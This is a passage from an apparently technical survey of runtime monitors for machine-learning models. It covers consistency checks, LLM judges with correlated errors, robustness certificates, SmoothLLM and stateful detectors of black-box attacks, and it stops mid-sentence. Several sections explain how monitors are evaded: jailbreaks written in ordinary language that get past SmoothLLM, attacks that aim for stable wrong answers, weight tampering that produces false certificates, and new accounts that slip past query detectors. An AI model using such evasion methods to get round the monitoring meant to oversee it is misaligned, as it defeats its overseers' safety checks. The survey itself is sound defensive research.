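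A better statistical estimate can reduce the number of answers that a consistency check must sample. The Bayesian method in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) needed 41 per cent fewer on average for the same performance, or about six instead of ten.

Kossen and colleagues avoided repeated sampling at runtime by training a probe to predict semantic entropy. For each training question, they generated one main answer and saved the model's activations. They then sampled ten more answers, calculated the entropy and labelled it high or low. They trained the probe, a logistic regression, to predict this label from the activations, so nobody had to mark the answers right or wrong.

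At runtime, the probe reads the activations from a single answer and adds almost no computation. One version reads the activations at the last token of the question, before the model writes anything. The system could then search for documents or decline to answer without first generating a reply it would have to discard.

The probes were less accurate than full sampling, but on unfamiliar topics they did better than probes trained directly on whether answers were correct. Even a probe that predicts entropy perfectly accepts every error the model repeats across samples, because the entropy of those answers is low. A probe trained on correctness can learn to recognise some of these errors, but its training requires answers marked correct or incorrect.

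Probes also require access to the model's activations, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have. It may be able to obtain token probabilities. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, use these to calculate the entropy at each token of a single answer. Their score is

CES = √(F(h_mean) × F(h_max))

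where h_mean and h_max are the average and highest token entropy in the answer, and F(h) is the share of tokens in known good answers with an entropy of at most h. If the average is higher than 80 per cent of those tokens and the maximum is higher than 95 per cent, the score is √(0.80 × 0.95), or 0.87. Across eight question sets and ten models, including GPT-4.1, the researchers found no statistically significant difference in performance between this score and methods that sample several answers.

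Entropy measures a model's confidence in one answer, so it is not strictly a consistency check, but it has a similar weakness. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) warns that a model can produce invented content with low entropy. For questions about citations, entropy was lower for invented answers than for correct ones, so a monitor has to look up the reference.

A third option is to have a second model judge the answer. This takes one more model call, and the compute it needs depends on the size of the judge and the length of its verdict. Operators can also have the judge look for jailbreaks by changing its instructions.

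| Method | Extra computing per answer | Access required | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten samples grouped by meaning | Ten more answers and 18 to 90 entailment checks | Text | Misses them |
| Probe for semantic entropy | Almost none after training | Activations | Misses them if its prediction is accurate |
| Token entropy of one answer | Almost none after calibration | Token probabilities | Misses those with low token entropy |
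| Second model as judge | One model call | Text | Can catch those that the judge does not share |

### Contradictions between related questions

All the sampling methods involve asking the model one question repeatedly. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed asking different questions whose answers constrain each other. For example, if a model gives Argentina a 50 per cent chance of winning a football World Cup but only a 40 per cent chance of getting through the group stage, at least one forecast is wrong, because a team must get through the group stage to win.

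Inconsistent answers prove that the model has made an error, but, as with two sensors that disagree, they do not show which answer is wrong. A monitor can find such errors without having the correct answers, because it needs only a relation that must hold between them.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with an event and its negation, in which a model gives a probability of 0.5 that a candidate will win an election and 0.7 that someone else will. Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, so the probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.2. If the model offered these prices for bets that pay $1 if won, a trader could sell it both for $1.20 and would have to pay out only $1.

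Paleka and colleagues use this idea of guaranteed profit to measure how serious a contradiction is. Under the market rules they assume, the score for a probability p of an event and q of its negation is

V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

The pair 0.5 and 0.7 scores 0.043. The threshold for a failed check is 0.01, roughly the score for 0.5 and 0.6. The formula gives higher scores to contradictions near certainty. For example, 0.89 and 0.01 score 0.057, although their total, like that of 0.5 and 0.6, differs from 1 by only 0.1.

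Fluri and colleagues found that GPT-4 strongly violated the negation rule on 10.9 per cent of question pairs, and a more complex rule about conditional probabilities on 58.8 per cent. Randomness accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations they found when rewording questions. Paleka and colleagues used a stricter threshold and found that o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed 52 to 58 per cent of the negation checks. Both groups designed these checks to evaluate models, and their results do not show how often newer assistants contradict themselves.

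A runtime monitor could apply the same idea by asking related questions in separate conversations. This can expose some errors that repeated sampling misses. For example, an assistant might say every time that a museum opened in 1974, but when asked who opened it, name a mayor who died in 1970. Each check requires at least one extra answer and a way to write the related question. Paleka and colleagues used a language model to write the questions and another model call to verify that they were logically related. If a question's meaning differs slightly from what was intended, two correct answers can look like a contradiction.

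Passing the checks is much weaker evidence of accuracy than failing them is of error. A forecaster that gives every event a 50 per cent probability passes the negation check but is useless. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to satisfy particular rules, the forecasts became more consistent on those rules but did not reliably become more accurate or more consistent on other rules.

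### Different models with the same wrong answer

If one model repeats an error, a model from another company might disagree with it. But language models, like redundant detectors, tend to fail on the same cases, and they often give the same wrong answer.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice results to measure how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. On the leaderboard with 71 models, the rate was 60 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if the models had chosen at random among the wrong options. On the leaderboard with 349 models and more options per question, it was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

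Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. Accurate models also shared more errors than weaker ones, even when their companies and architectures differed. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have chosen the same one.

Comparing answers across several models can still miss errors, because models often make the same ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was correct on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model reached 90.5 per cent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent, but the vote did not show which one.

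*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. It cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an unexpected event makes every reasonable forecast wrong in the same direction.

The choice of judge can matter a lot. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges of paired replies, one of which was better. The errors of six leading commercial models had an average correlation of 0.44. Six such judges provide about as much information as 1.9 independent ones, by the standard formula for averaging correlated votes, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). Judges from different companies shared almost as many errors as judges from the same company.

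Pairs of one leading model and one open model had a correlation of only 0.07. The open judges were less accurate on these replies, so an operator who pairs the two types gets more independent judgments but has to expect more false alarms from the weaker judge's mistakes.

The average correlation between pairs of models can also understate how often all the models fail on the same question. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared 15 leading models on two sets of questions. All 15 were wrong on 16 of 480 questions in one set and 6 of 200 in the other, or about 3 per cent of each. Both rates were far higher than the average correlation would suggest, although the counts are small.

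## Robustness monitors that test the neighbourhood of an input

Comparing the outputs of different models misses the errors they share. A robustness monitor needs only one model. It relies on the observation that inputs that cause errors, and inputs crafted as attacks, tend to lie close to inputs for which the model gives a different answer.

In *A Cascade of Checkers for Run-time Certification of Local Robustness*, Mangal and Păsăreanu (2022) argue for checking the stability of each answer while the system runs, because tests before release cannot cover every image a camera will take.

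### The robustness radius

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, define the robustness radius of a network f at an input x as

R(f, x) = max{η : f(y) = f(x) for every y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ η}

where ‖y − x‖ is the distance between the two inputs. Researchers mostly use one of two distances. The maximum distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. The Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and an attacker brightens 100 pixels by 0.05 each, the maximum distance is 0.05 and the Euclidean distance is 0.5.

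This definition suits a classifier, which picks one label from a fixed list. The runway detector outputs coordinates, and almost any change to the image shifts them a little, so its engineers would have to replace f(y) = f(x) with a tolerance, for example that no corner moves by more than two pixels. The image experiments below all used classifiers.

### Flagging inputs with a small radius

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no input within a given distance changes the network's answer. It tests one distance at a time, so Liu and colleagues found the radius by binary search. They started with the range from 0 to 0.256 and tested the midpoint, 0.128. If the proof succeeded, they continued with the upper half, and otherwise with the lower half. After nine rounds, the range was narrower than 0.001.

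A complete verifier always determines whether the answer is stable, but it is slow. On a network of about 100 neurons that classified handwritten digits, each call took 11 seconds on average, so nine calls would take more than a minute and a half per digit. Running time grows exponentially with the number of neurons. A monitor with a fixed threshold needs only one call, but 11 seconds is still far too long for a landing aircraft.

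For larger networks, the researchers used an incomplete verifier, which is faster but sometimes fails to prove that a stable answer is stable. They tested it on a digit classifier with 98.62 per cent accuracy, using 100 images from each category. The table shows the share of images the monitor rejected at three thresholds. The FGSM attack changes the image in a single step of fixed size, while C&W and HopSkipJump search for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer.

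| Threshold | Correctly classified | Natural errors | FGSM, step 0.1 | FGSM, step 0.05 | C&W | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 0% | 49% | 62% | 87% | 89% | 100% |
| 0.010 | 3% | 75% | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.016 | 24% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Even with the strong result in the middle row, the monitor would raise about three false alarms for every error it caught, because natural errors are rare on this task. Among 10,000 digits, the classifier would get 138 wrong, and the monitor would flag about 100 of these and about 300 correct answers.

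The method did worse on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, where the network's accuracy was only 73.66 per cent. The average radius was 0.0017 for correctly classified photographs and 0.0016 to 0.0017 for FGSM examples, so no threshold could separate them. Liu and colleagues attributed this to the network's low accuracy. The verifiers available to them could not handle more accurate network designs.

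### Attacks that aim for a stable wrong answer

C&W and HopSkipJump examples are easy to catch because these attacks search for the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer. Their examples therefore lie just past the decision boundary, where the radius is tiny. FGSM examples can lie further from the boundary. On the digit classifier, doubling FGSM's step size raised the average radius from 0.0032 to 0.0055.

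An attacker who knows about the monitor can keep altering the image until the wrong label is stable. A threshold of 0.01 rules out only attacks that change no pixel by more than 0.01. In those attacks, the original image lies within the region that the verifier tests and has a different label, so the proof fails. An attacker who can change each pixel by 0.1 can move ten times as far from the original image.

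Liu and colleagues recognised this problem but did not test such an attack. They suggested also checking whether the radii of recent inputs are normally distributed, as those of correctly classified images often are. For nine of their 34 networks, however, even the radii of correctly classified images failed this test. A single attack with an ordinary radius would also barely affect the distribution.

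A small radius is therefore a warning sign, but a capable attacker can avoid producing it. A proof that the answer is stable within a distance ε gives a firmer guarantee, because it rules out every attack that changes the input by no more than ε. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) studies attacks that instead aim to make the proof fail, so that the system keeps resorting to its fallback.

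### Faster proofs from rough bounds

An incomplete verifier saves time by calculating a range for each neuron instead of considering every possible input. Suppose a network copies its input x into two neurons, a and b, and the winning class leads its rival by a − b + 0.1. Because a and b are always equal, the lead is always 0.1 and the answer never changes.

If x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, a verifier that handles the neurons separately computes that same range for both. Its bounds on a − b are therefore −0.2 and 0.2, which would allow the lead to be as low as −0.1. It can certify the answer only if x varies by less than 0.05 in either direction, although the true radius is unlimited. Better verifiers track how neurons are related, but they must still approximate at many steps.

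For the network of about 100 neurons, the approximate radii were between 44 and 100 per cent of the exact ones, except for some that were 0. Each call took about a quarter of a second, and the average ranged from 0.07 to 2.7 seconds across all the networks Liu and colleagues tried. The approximation can cause unnecessary alarms, but it does not make the verifier certify an unstable answer.

### Lipschitz bounds computed in advance

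Much of the work does not depend on the input, so developers can do it before deployment. A Lipschitz constant limits how much a function's output can change relative to a change in its input. A classifier calculates a score for each class and picks the highest. If L is a Lipschitz constant for the difference between the two top scores, the answer cannot switch from one class to the other within a Euclidean distance ε as long as

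highest score − rival's score > L × ε

Suppose an image scores 7 for "runway" and 4 for "taxiway", and L, the most the lead can shrink per unit of change in the input, is 8. A change of 0.3 can reduce the lead of 3 by at most 2.4, so the monitor certifies the answer at that distance. At 0.4 the possible reduction is 3.2, which exceeds the lead, so the monitor raises an alarm. It repeats the comparison for every other class.

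Developers calculate L from the weights of each layer, which form a matrix. The matrix's operator norm is the greatest factor by which it can stretch a list of numbers. Multiplying the norms of all the layers gives a bound for the whole network, with an adjustment in the last layer for the two classes being compared. The bound is usually too high, because the changes that one layer stretches most are rarely those that the next layer stretches most. Developers can reduce this problem by training the network to keep the bound small.

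*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) describes such a monitor, written in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks proofs about the code. Calculating the bounds took 17 minutes for a digit classifier and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 classifier. After that, each check took about 8 milliseconds, whatever the size of the network.

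They had good reason to verify the code, because they found errors in an earlier certifier. When they repeatedly halved the weights in one layer of a digit classifier and doubled them in the next, the earlier certifier calculated bounds that were far too low. It then certified almost every test image as robust within a distance of 1.58, but they found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the 10,000 images.

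The verified program handles only fully connected networks of a simple type. It does not yet handle the convolutional networks common in image recognition.

### Certified answers that are wrong

A certificate shows that an answer is stable, but the answer may still be wrong. The results of Tobler and colleagues are enough to calculate how much this matters. The figures in the table apply to a monitor that flags every answer it cannot certify. Fashion MNIST is a set of small images of clothing.

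| Images | ε | Wrong before monitoring | Certified | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.3 | 1.6% | 95.7% | 0.013 | 0.003 | 0.030 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 10.9% | 83.7% | 0.068 | 0.041 | 0.096 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 42.3% | 46.1% | 0.321 | 0.102 | 0.218 |

On CIFAR-10, 22 per cent of the certified answers were wrong, compared with 42 per cent of all answers. The monitor therefore helped, but it also rejected more than a third of the correct answers. These results are partly due to the simple type of network. More advanced networks give certified, correct answers for 78.1 per cent of inputs at the same distance, compared with 36 per cent here, but nobody has formally verified their certifiers.

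The certified distances are also small. Brightening every pixel of a 28 by 28 digit image by 1 per cent of the full range moves it a Euclidean distance of 0.28, almost the whole certified distance of 0.3. A change in daylight over a runway alters an image far more, so such a certificate would not cover it. The certificate also would not reveal a mistake such as the mislabelled paved strip, because the detector could repeat that mistake for every image in the neighbourhood.

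### Rounding errors

The proof in Dafny assumes that the network calculates with exact numbers, but real networks round. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) showed that rounding can make a certificate false. In the three classifiers that Tobler and colleagues used, Murray found pairs of inputs that were within a certified distance of each other but got different answers because of rounding. These distances were at most about two millionths. A search among ordinary test images found no such pairs at the distances in the table above.

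Someone who controls the weights can make the problem much worse. Murray added one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and changed the output layer to subtract the effect. The two changes nearly cancel out in exact arithmetic, but 32-bit numbers close to one million are 0.0625 apart, so smaller differences between neurons disappear. The altered network's accuracy was still 98.33 per cent, and the verified program certified 9,549 of 10,000 images. Murray found false certificates for 24 of them and, after a similar change to the CIFAR-10 classifier, for 370 images (7.9 per cent of those certified). This is a risk for anyone who downloads a network from a source they don't trust.

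Murray's solution is to require a larger lead, with an allowance for the greatest possible rounding error:

highest score − rival's score > L × ε + rounding allowance

The new check rejected all the false certificates Murray had found. On digits, it reduced the share of images both certified and correctly classified only from 95.4 to 95.2 per cent. On CIFAR-10, the share fell from 36.0 to 17.0 per cent, or to 27.5 per cent when Murray measured the network's rounding errors in advance. With 16-bit arithmetic, the check certified no images.

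It took 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop. GPUPoly, an incomplete verifier that can also allow for rounding, took 92 to 547 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics processor. Murray also cut the time needed to calculate the CIFAR-10 bounds from 19 hours to about 20 seconds. A proof assistant has checked the theory, but nobody has verified the new program.

### Certifying a vote over noisy copies

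Randomized smoothing works without access to the network's weights. The system adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the network on each and outputs the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the network picks the winning class with probability p_A, the vote is stable within a Euclidean distance of

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, derived a slightly more general formula that also uses the probability of the second most common class.

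With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and R is 0.64. To see why, suppose an attacker moves the input by a distance d. All the noisy copies move with it, and in the worst case the probability of the winning class falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ)

At d = 0.3 this is 0.75, so the class keeps its majority. At d = 0.64 it is 0.5, and the class could lose its majority. Cohen and colleagues proved that nobody can certify a larger distance from these probabilities alone.

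A monitor has to estimate p_A from a limited number of copies. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) explains that the monitor uses a cautious lower estimate and abstains if that estimate is below 0.5. The table shows the result when 90 per cent of the copies vote for one class and the operator accepts a 0.1 per cent risk that the estimate is too high.

| Noisy copies | Lower estimate of p_A | Certified distance |
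|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.775 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.867 | 0.56 |
| 10,000 | 0.890 | 0.61 |
| 100,000 | 0.897 | 0.63 |

Using 1,000 copies gives most of the achievable distance, but a camera that takes ten frames per second would then require 10,000 network runs per second. The certificate also covers only the vote, so it gives no guarantee if the system outputs the network's answer to the original image instead.

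According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), smoothing could certify networks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, when other methods could not. However, a distance of 0.64 allows a smaller change per value when spread across a larger image. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and changing each by 0.0017, less than half a step on the usual scale from 0 to 255, reaches that distance.

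More noise increases the distance only if the network still recognises the image. With σ = 0.25, a distance of 0.64 would require 99.5 per cent agreement. With σ = 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of half the pixel range and could hide a distant runway.

### Checkers in sequence

A system can also run several checkers on one network, starting with a cheap one. Mangal and Păsăreanu used three steps:

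1. A Lipschitz check certifies the answer if it can.
2. If it fails, an attack program searches for a nearby input that changes the answer. If it finds one, the monitor raises an alarm.
3. If the attack fails too, an exact verifier looks for either a proof or a counterexample.

They tested this sequence on handwritten digits and on a network that predicts how alert a driver is from sensor data.

| Task | ε | Certified in step 1 | Counterexample in step 2 | Settled in step 3 | Unresolved |
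|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.3 | 92.11% | 7.12% | 0.76% | 0.01% |
| Digits | 1.58 | 45.02% | 49.52% | 5.28% | 0.18% |
| Driver alertness | 0.05 | 54.36% | 35.77% | 8.49% | 1.38% |
| Driver alertness | 0.15 | 42.19% | 45.68% | 10.9% | 1.23% |

Some inputs remained unresolved because the exact verifier could not directly test the round regions that Euclidean distance defines.

The exact verifier is meant to prevent unnecessary alarms when the Lipschitz check fails on a stable answer, but it almost always found a counterexample. It proved stability for only about two of the 11,819 driver inputs (0.02 per cent) at the smaller distance, and for none in the other three tests. The Lipschitz check alone would have produced almost the same alarms. One likely reason is that the researchers had trained both networks to pass this check, so the later steps may be more useful for networks with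 ordinary training.

Even a perfect exact verifier would prevent only the alarms on stable answers. The monitor would still flag answers that are correct but unstable. On the driver data, a monitor with such a verifier would have raised an alarm on more than 45 per cent of inputs, even at the smaller distance.

*Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) describes a sequence of verifiers that also reduces the computation within each input. The sequence compares the winning class with each rival separately and passes only the unresolved rivals to a verifier that needs more computation. If the most precise verifier fails on any rival, the process stops because the answer can no longer be certified.

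### Ensembles with false certificates

Some ensembles run several networks in sequence, each with its own checker, and use the answer of the first network that its checker certifies. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proved that such an ensemble can produce false certificates even if every individual certificate is valid. A sequence of checkers on one network does not have this problem, because every proof is about the same network.

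Take two images, x and x′, that are less than ε apart:

| Image | Network 1 | Network 2 | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | Taxiway, not certified | Runway, certified | Runway, certified |
| x′ | Taxiway, certified | Runway, not certified | Taxiway, certified |

Neither network changes its answer between the two images, so both individual certificates are valid. But the ensemble switches from one network to the other, which changes its answer and makes its certificate for x false.

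Mangal and colleagues wrote an attack that exploits this switch and tried it on existing ensembles for digits and CIFAR-10. In the worst cases, they found adversarial examples for 88 per cent of the images that an ensemble had classified correctly and certified. One ensemble's accuracy fell to 11 per cent under attack, although its certificates implied at least 97 per cent. The ensembles were almost always less robust than their best single network. They also designed a weighted vote with valid certificates, but whether it improves on a single network depends on how similar the networks are.

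### Altered copies of a prompt

A monitor can also skip the radius calculation, run the model on a few altered copies of the input and compare the answers. Feature squeezing does this for images, using simplified copies. A related monitor by Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025) needs no extra copies because it compares each input with stored past inputs.

SmoothLLM (Robey et al., 2023) applies the idea to language models. It makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each and generates a reply to every copy. It checks which replies comply with a harmful request and returns one that agrees with the majority. An operator could use this as a monitor by raising an alarm when the model answers the original prompt but refuses most of the copies.

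The method targets jailbreaks that add a string of odd characters, found by automated search, to a request. Such strings often stop working after small changes. For example, if a 100-character string fails once two characters change, and each character has a 10 per cent chance of changing, the string would still work in only about one copy in 3,000.

A jailbreak written in ordinary sentences can still work when it contains typing errors, just as a normal request can. If it has an 80 per cent chance of working in each altered copy, it has a 97 per cent chance of working in a majority of ten copies. SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes that changing a few characters breaks the attack, which is not true of ordinary-language jailbreaks. The method therefore defends against one family of attacks, and an assistant needs other protection against the rest.

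Small changes are also more likely to alter the meaning of text than of images. Changing one digit in a sum changes the correct answer, and changing "now" to "not" can reverse an instruction. Some copies will therefore produce different replies even without an attack. Generating replies to ten copies also takes about as much computation as sampling ten answers for a consistency check.

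## Monitors that compare each input with earlier ones

A monitor can store the inputs that the model has already processed and search them for close neighbours of each new input, instead of running the model on altered copies of it. If a close neighbour received a different answer, the model is unstable in that area. The search can also show that one person is sending a long run of nearly identical inputs, possibly to find an adversarial example.

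### Close inputs with different answers

Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, built a tool called Clemont for the first problem. They call a sequence of inputs x₁ to xₙ with outputs z₁ to zₙ robust at runtime if, for every pair i and j,

d_X(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≤ ε implies d_Z(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≤ δ

where d_X is the distance between two inputs and d_Z the distance between two outputs. For a classifier, any change of label can count as too large a difference. For the runway detector, with a tolerance of two pixels, the monitor would raise an alarm if two images within ε of each other led to runway corners five pixels apart.

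The robustness radius covers every possible input around an image, whereas this definition covers only inputs the system has received. A model may therefore have a tiny radius around an image and never cause an alarm, if nobody sends a nearby image that would change the model's answer.

Developers can choose the distance to suit the task. For images, it can compare pixels or embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a second network calculates to represent what an image shows. It can also compare people's records, in which case the definition expresses individual fairness, the requirement that a model treat similar people similarly. For example, two loan applicants with almost the same income and debts should get the same decision.

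### Searching the history

Gupta and colleagues turn the task into a standard problem called fixed-radius nearest-neighbour search, which means finding every stored point within a given distance of a new one. They treat each input and its output as a single point and define the distance between two points as

d_Q = d_X(x, x′) if d_Z(z, z′) > δ, and infinity otherwise.

Cases with similar outputs are therefore infinitely far apart, and a search with radius ε returns only the cases that conflict with the new one. Suppose ε is 0.03 and the model labels a new image "runway". If one stored image at an input distance of 0.01 is labeled "runway" and another at 0.02 is labeled "taxiway", the search returns only the second.

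The simplest method compares the new input with every stored one. If each input has d values and the history contains n inputs, this takes on the order of d × n steps. With 10,000 stored photographs of 150,528 values each, checking one new photograph takes about 1.5 billion steps.

An index can reduce this work. A k-d tree, for example, repeatedly divides the space of inputs in two, so a search can skip regions that are too far away. But most such indexes are designed for a fixed collection, and rebuilding one after every input would take too long. Clemont therefore keeps recent inputs in a small buffer and searches it by brute force. When the buffer is full, the tool adds the buffered inputs to the main history and rebuilds the index.

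The best buffer size depends on how long rebuilding and comparing take. Suppose a rebuild takes 10 seconds and comparing two inputs takes a microsecond. A buffer of 100 inputs adds about 100 milliseconds per input on average, almost all of it for rebuilding. A buffer of one million adds about 500 milliseconds, almost all of it for searching the buffer. With about 4,500 inputs, the two times are equal and total 4.5 milliseconds. Despite this low average, the monitor still pauses for 10 seconds during each rebuild, and Gupta and colleagues leave the handling of inputs that arrive while it is busy to future work.

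Their second method needs no rebuilding. It divides the range of each value into intervals of width ε, so that every input falls into a box. A binary decision diagram, a compact way to store a large set of yes-or-no facts, records which boxes contain earlier inputs. There are three possible results for a new input:

- If its own box and all adjacent boxes are empty, it has no close neighbours.
- If only its own box contains earlier inputs, all of them are close neighbours.
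- If an adjacent box contains earlier inputs, the monitor has to measure their distances, because some may be too far away.

With ε = 0.1, the value 0.34 is close enough to 0.41 but not to 0.49, although both lie in the adjacent interval. The method works only with the maximum distance, under which two inputs are close if they are close in every value. Several processors can therefore share the search. Each one checks some of the values, and the monitor keeps only the stored inputs that all of them found.

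### Three records from separate tests

Gupta and colleagues report that Clemont takes from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per decision for models with more than 350 million parameters and inputs with about 150,000 values. They also ran it on 10.5 million decisions. These figures come from different tests.

| Test | Decisions | Values per input | Largest model | Brute-force time per decision | Memory |
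|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 20,000 | 3,072 | 366 million parameters | 3.7 milliseconds | 2.2 GB |
| ImageNet photographs | 10,000 | 150,528 | 198 million parameters | 0.26 seconds | 64 GB |
| Physics measurements | 10.5 million | 12 or 24 | None (artificial outputs) | Varied with length of history | Not comparable |

The search gets harder as the number of values and the length of the history increase. The size of the model has no effect because the monitor doesn't use the model's internals. If time and memory grew in proportion to both, a history of 10.5 million ImageNet photographs would need about 67 terabytes of memory, and each decision would take more than four minutes on average.

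Indexes did not help in the photograph tests. On ImageNet, a k-d tree took 7.7 seconds per decision, about 30 times as long as brute force. The decision diagrams were fastest on the physics data when inputs had few values and ε was large, but slowest on images with many values.

The researchers altered some of the photographs, so the number of alarms does not measure how often a model would contradict itself in ordinary use, but it can be used to compare models. On CIFAR-10, the most robust model from a public benchmark caused about 80 per cent fewer alarms than the least robust one. On CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, the reduction was only 8 per cent.

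Some models often made inconsistent decisions even without attacks. On COMPAS, a set of records about criminal defendants, 55 per cent of one model's decisions conflicted with an earlier decision about a similar person. For a version trained to be fair, the figure was still 41 per cent.

### Exact alarms and missing neighbours

Clemont uses an exact search, so every alarm identifies two inputs within ε of each other whose outputs differ by more than δ, and the monitor finds every such pair in its history. Approximate searches would be faster but could miss pairs or report false ones.

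An exact alarm does not always indicate an error, because similar inputs sometimes need different answers. For example, applicants aged 17 and 18 may be on different sides of a legal limit. If both inputs should get the same answer, the alarm does not show which answer is wrong. If the earlier answer was wrong, the system has already acted on it, and the monitor is now flagging a correct answer, which reduces availability without improving safety.

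Clemont lists all the earlier cases that conflict with the new one for a reviewer to examine. The list leaves out neighbours that received the same answer, so anyone who wants to know which answer is more common has to look those up separately.

The monitor cannot raise an alarm if it has no close neighbour to compare with the input. For example, the first image of a snow-covered runway cannot cause an alarm, however wrong the detector's answer is. In a test with blurred, noisy and otherwise degraded photographs, more severe damage led to fewer alarms for most kinds of damage. Gupta and colleagues suspect that the damaged photographs differed so much from the originals that the monitor no longer counted them as neighbours.

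Like other consistency checks, the monitor also misses mistakes that the model repeats, and a longer history does not help.

For a chat assistant, the method could catch some errors without generating extra answers. If the assistant tells one user that a museum opened in 1962 and another that it opened in 1974, a monitor could flag the second answer. The monitor would need an embedding that places similar questions close together and a way to compare the meaning of the answers. Clemont's published tests cover images and tables of data but not text.

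### Long runs of near-identical queries

Someone with a copy of a classifier can calculate how to alter an image so that the classifier gets it wrong, but someone who can only use it over the internet has to find the alteration by trial and error. They send an image, look at the answer, change the image slightly and send it again, often thousands of times.

A stateful detector looks for this search by keeping a record of past queries. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a version that keeps a separate record for each account:

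1. A neural network turns each image into a list of 256 numbers. The researchers trained it to give similar lists for an image and a slightly rotated, shifted or brightened copy.
2. The detector finds the 50 closest earlier queries from the same account and calculates their average distance from the new one.
3. If the average is below a threshold, the detector raises an alarm. The service can then close the account and delete its record.

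The detector's threshold is the value at which it would flag 0.1 per cent of the training images if someone sent them all in random order. Unlike Clemont, the detector works without checking whether the model's answers differ.

On CIFAR-10, one standard attack needed about 14,700 queries to produce an adversarial example and caused 288 alarms. Another needed about 325,000 queries and caused 6,377. Both attacks caused about one alarm for every 51 queries, which is close to the detector's maximum rate because it needs 50 earlier queries for comparison. Both still succeeded every time, but if each alarm closes an account, the attacker has to keep opening new ones. The defence therefore depends on accounts being expensive or difficult to create.

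Chen and colleagues note that their detector cannot catch attacks that send no test queries. An attacker can train a similar model, search for an adversarial example on that model and send only the finished image. An attacker who wants any misclassified image, without starting from a particular one, can try different photographs until one is misclassified, which takes about 13 attempts if the classifier is 92 per cent accurate.

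Stateful detectors are more useful for online services than for the runway camera, because an attacker cannot easily send thousands of test images to an aircraft. The attacker might, however, be able to run the search on a copy of the aircraft's detector.

### Fingerprints shared across accounts

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector that compares queries from all accounts. The detector first rounds pixel values to steps of 50 on the scale from 0 to 255, which removes most very small changes. It then slides a window of 20 values along the image, one value at a time, and calculates a hash for each position. A hash is a short code that is the same for identical data but completely different after any change.

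A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and therefore 3,053 windows. The detector keeps 50 of the window hashes, chosen by their numerical order, as the image's fingerprint. It flags a query if more than 25 of these hashes match the fingerprint of an earlier one. Changing one value affects at most 20 windows, so on average fewer than one of the 50 hashes changes. The service adds a secret random value to each calculation so that attackers cannot predict which hashes it will keep.

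Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks on four image classifiers. The monitor detected every attack before it succeeded, with a false-alarm rate below 0.1 per cent. It flagged four of the attacks after two to seven queries on average, and the fifth after 19 to 48.

An attacker whose account is closed can continue with another one, so Blacklight, the detector by Li and colleagues, rejects every flagged query and leaves the account open. This also does less harm after a false alarm than closing an innocent person's account. In Li and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the detector by Chen and colleagues flagged less than 2 per cent of attack queries because it clears its record after each alarm. Attackers who continued with new accounts succeeded in 78 to 100 per cent of cases. Blacklight flagged between 69 and nearly 100 per cent of attack queries, and no attack succeeded within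 100,000 queries.

These results mostly involved known attacks. Later evaluations found that attackers who adapt to a detector can often evade it by making their queries less similar, as *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) explains.

### Harmless queries that look alike

Detectors based on similarity have to use one threshold for attackers and everyone else. If two queries match whenever their distance is at most τ, then

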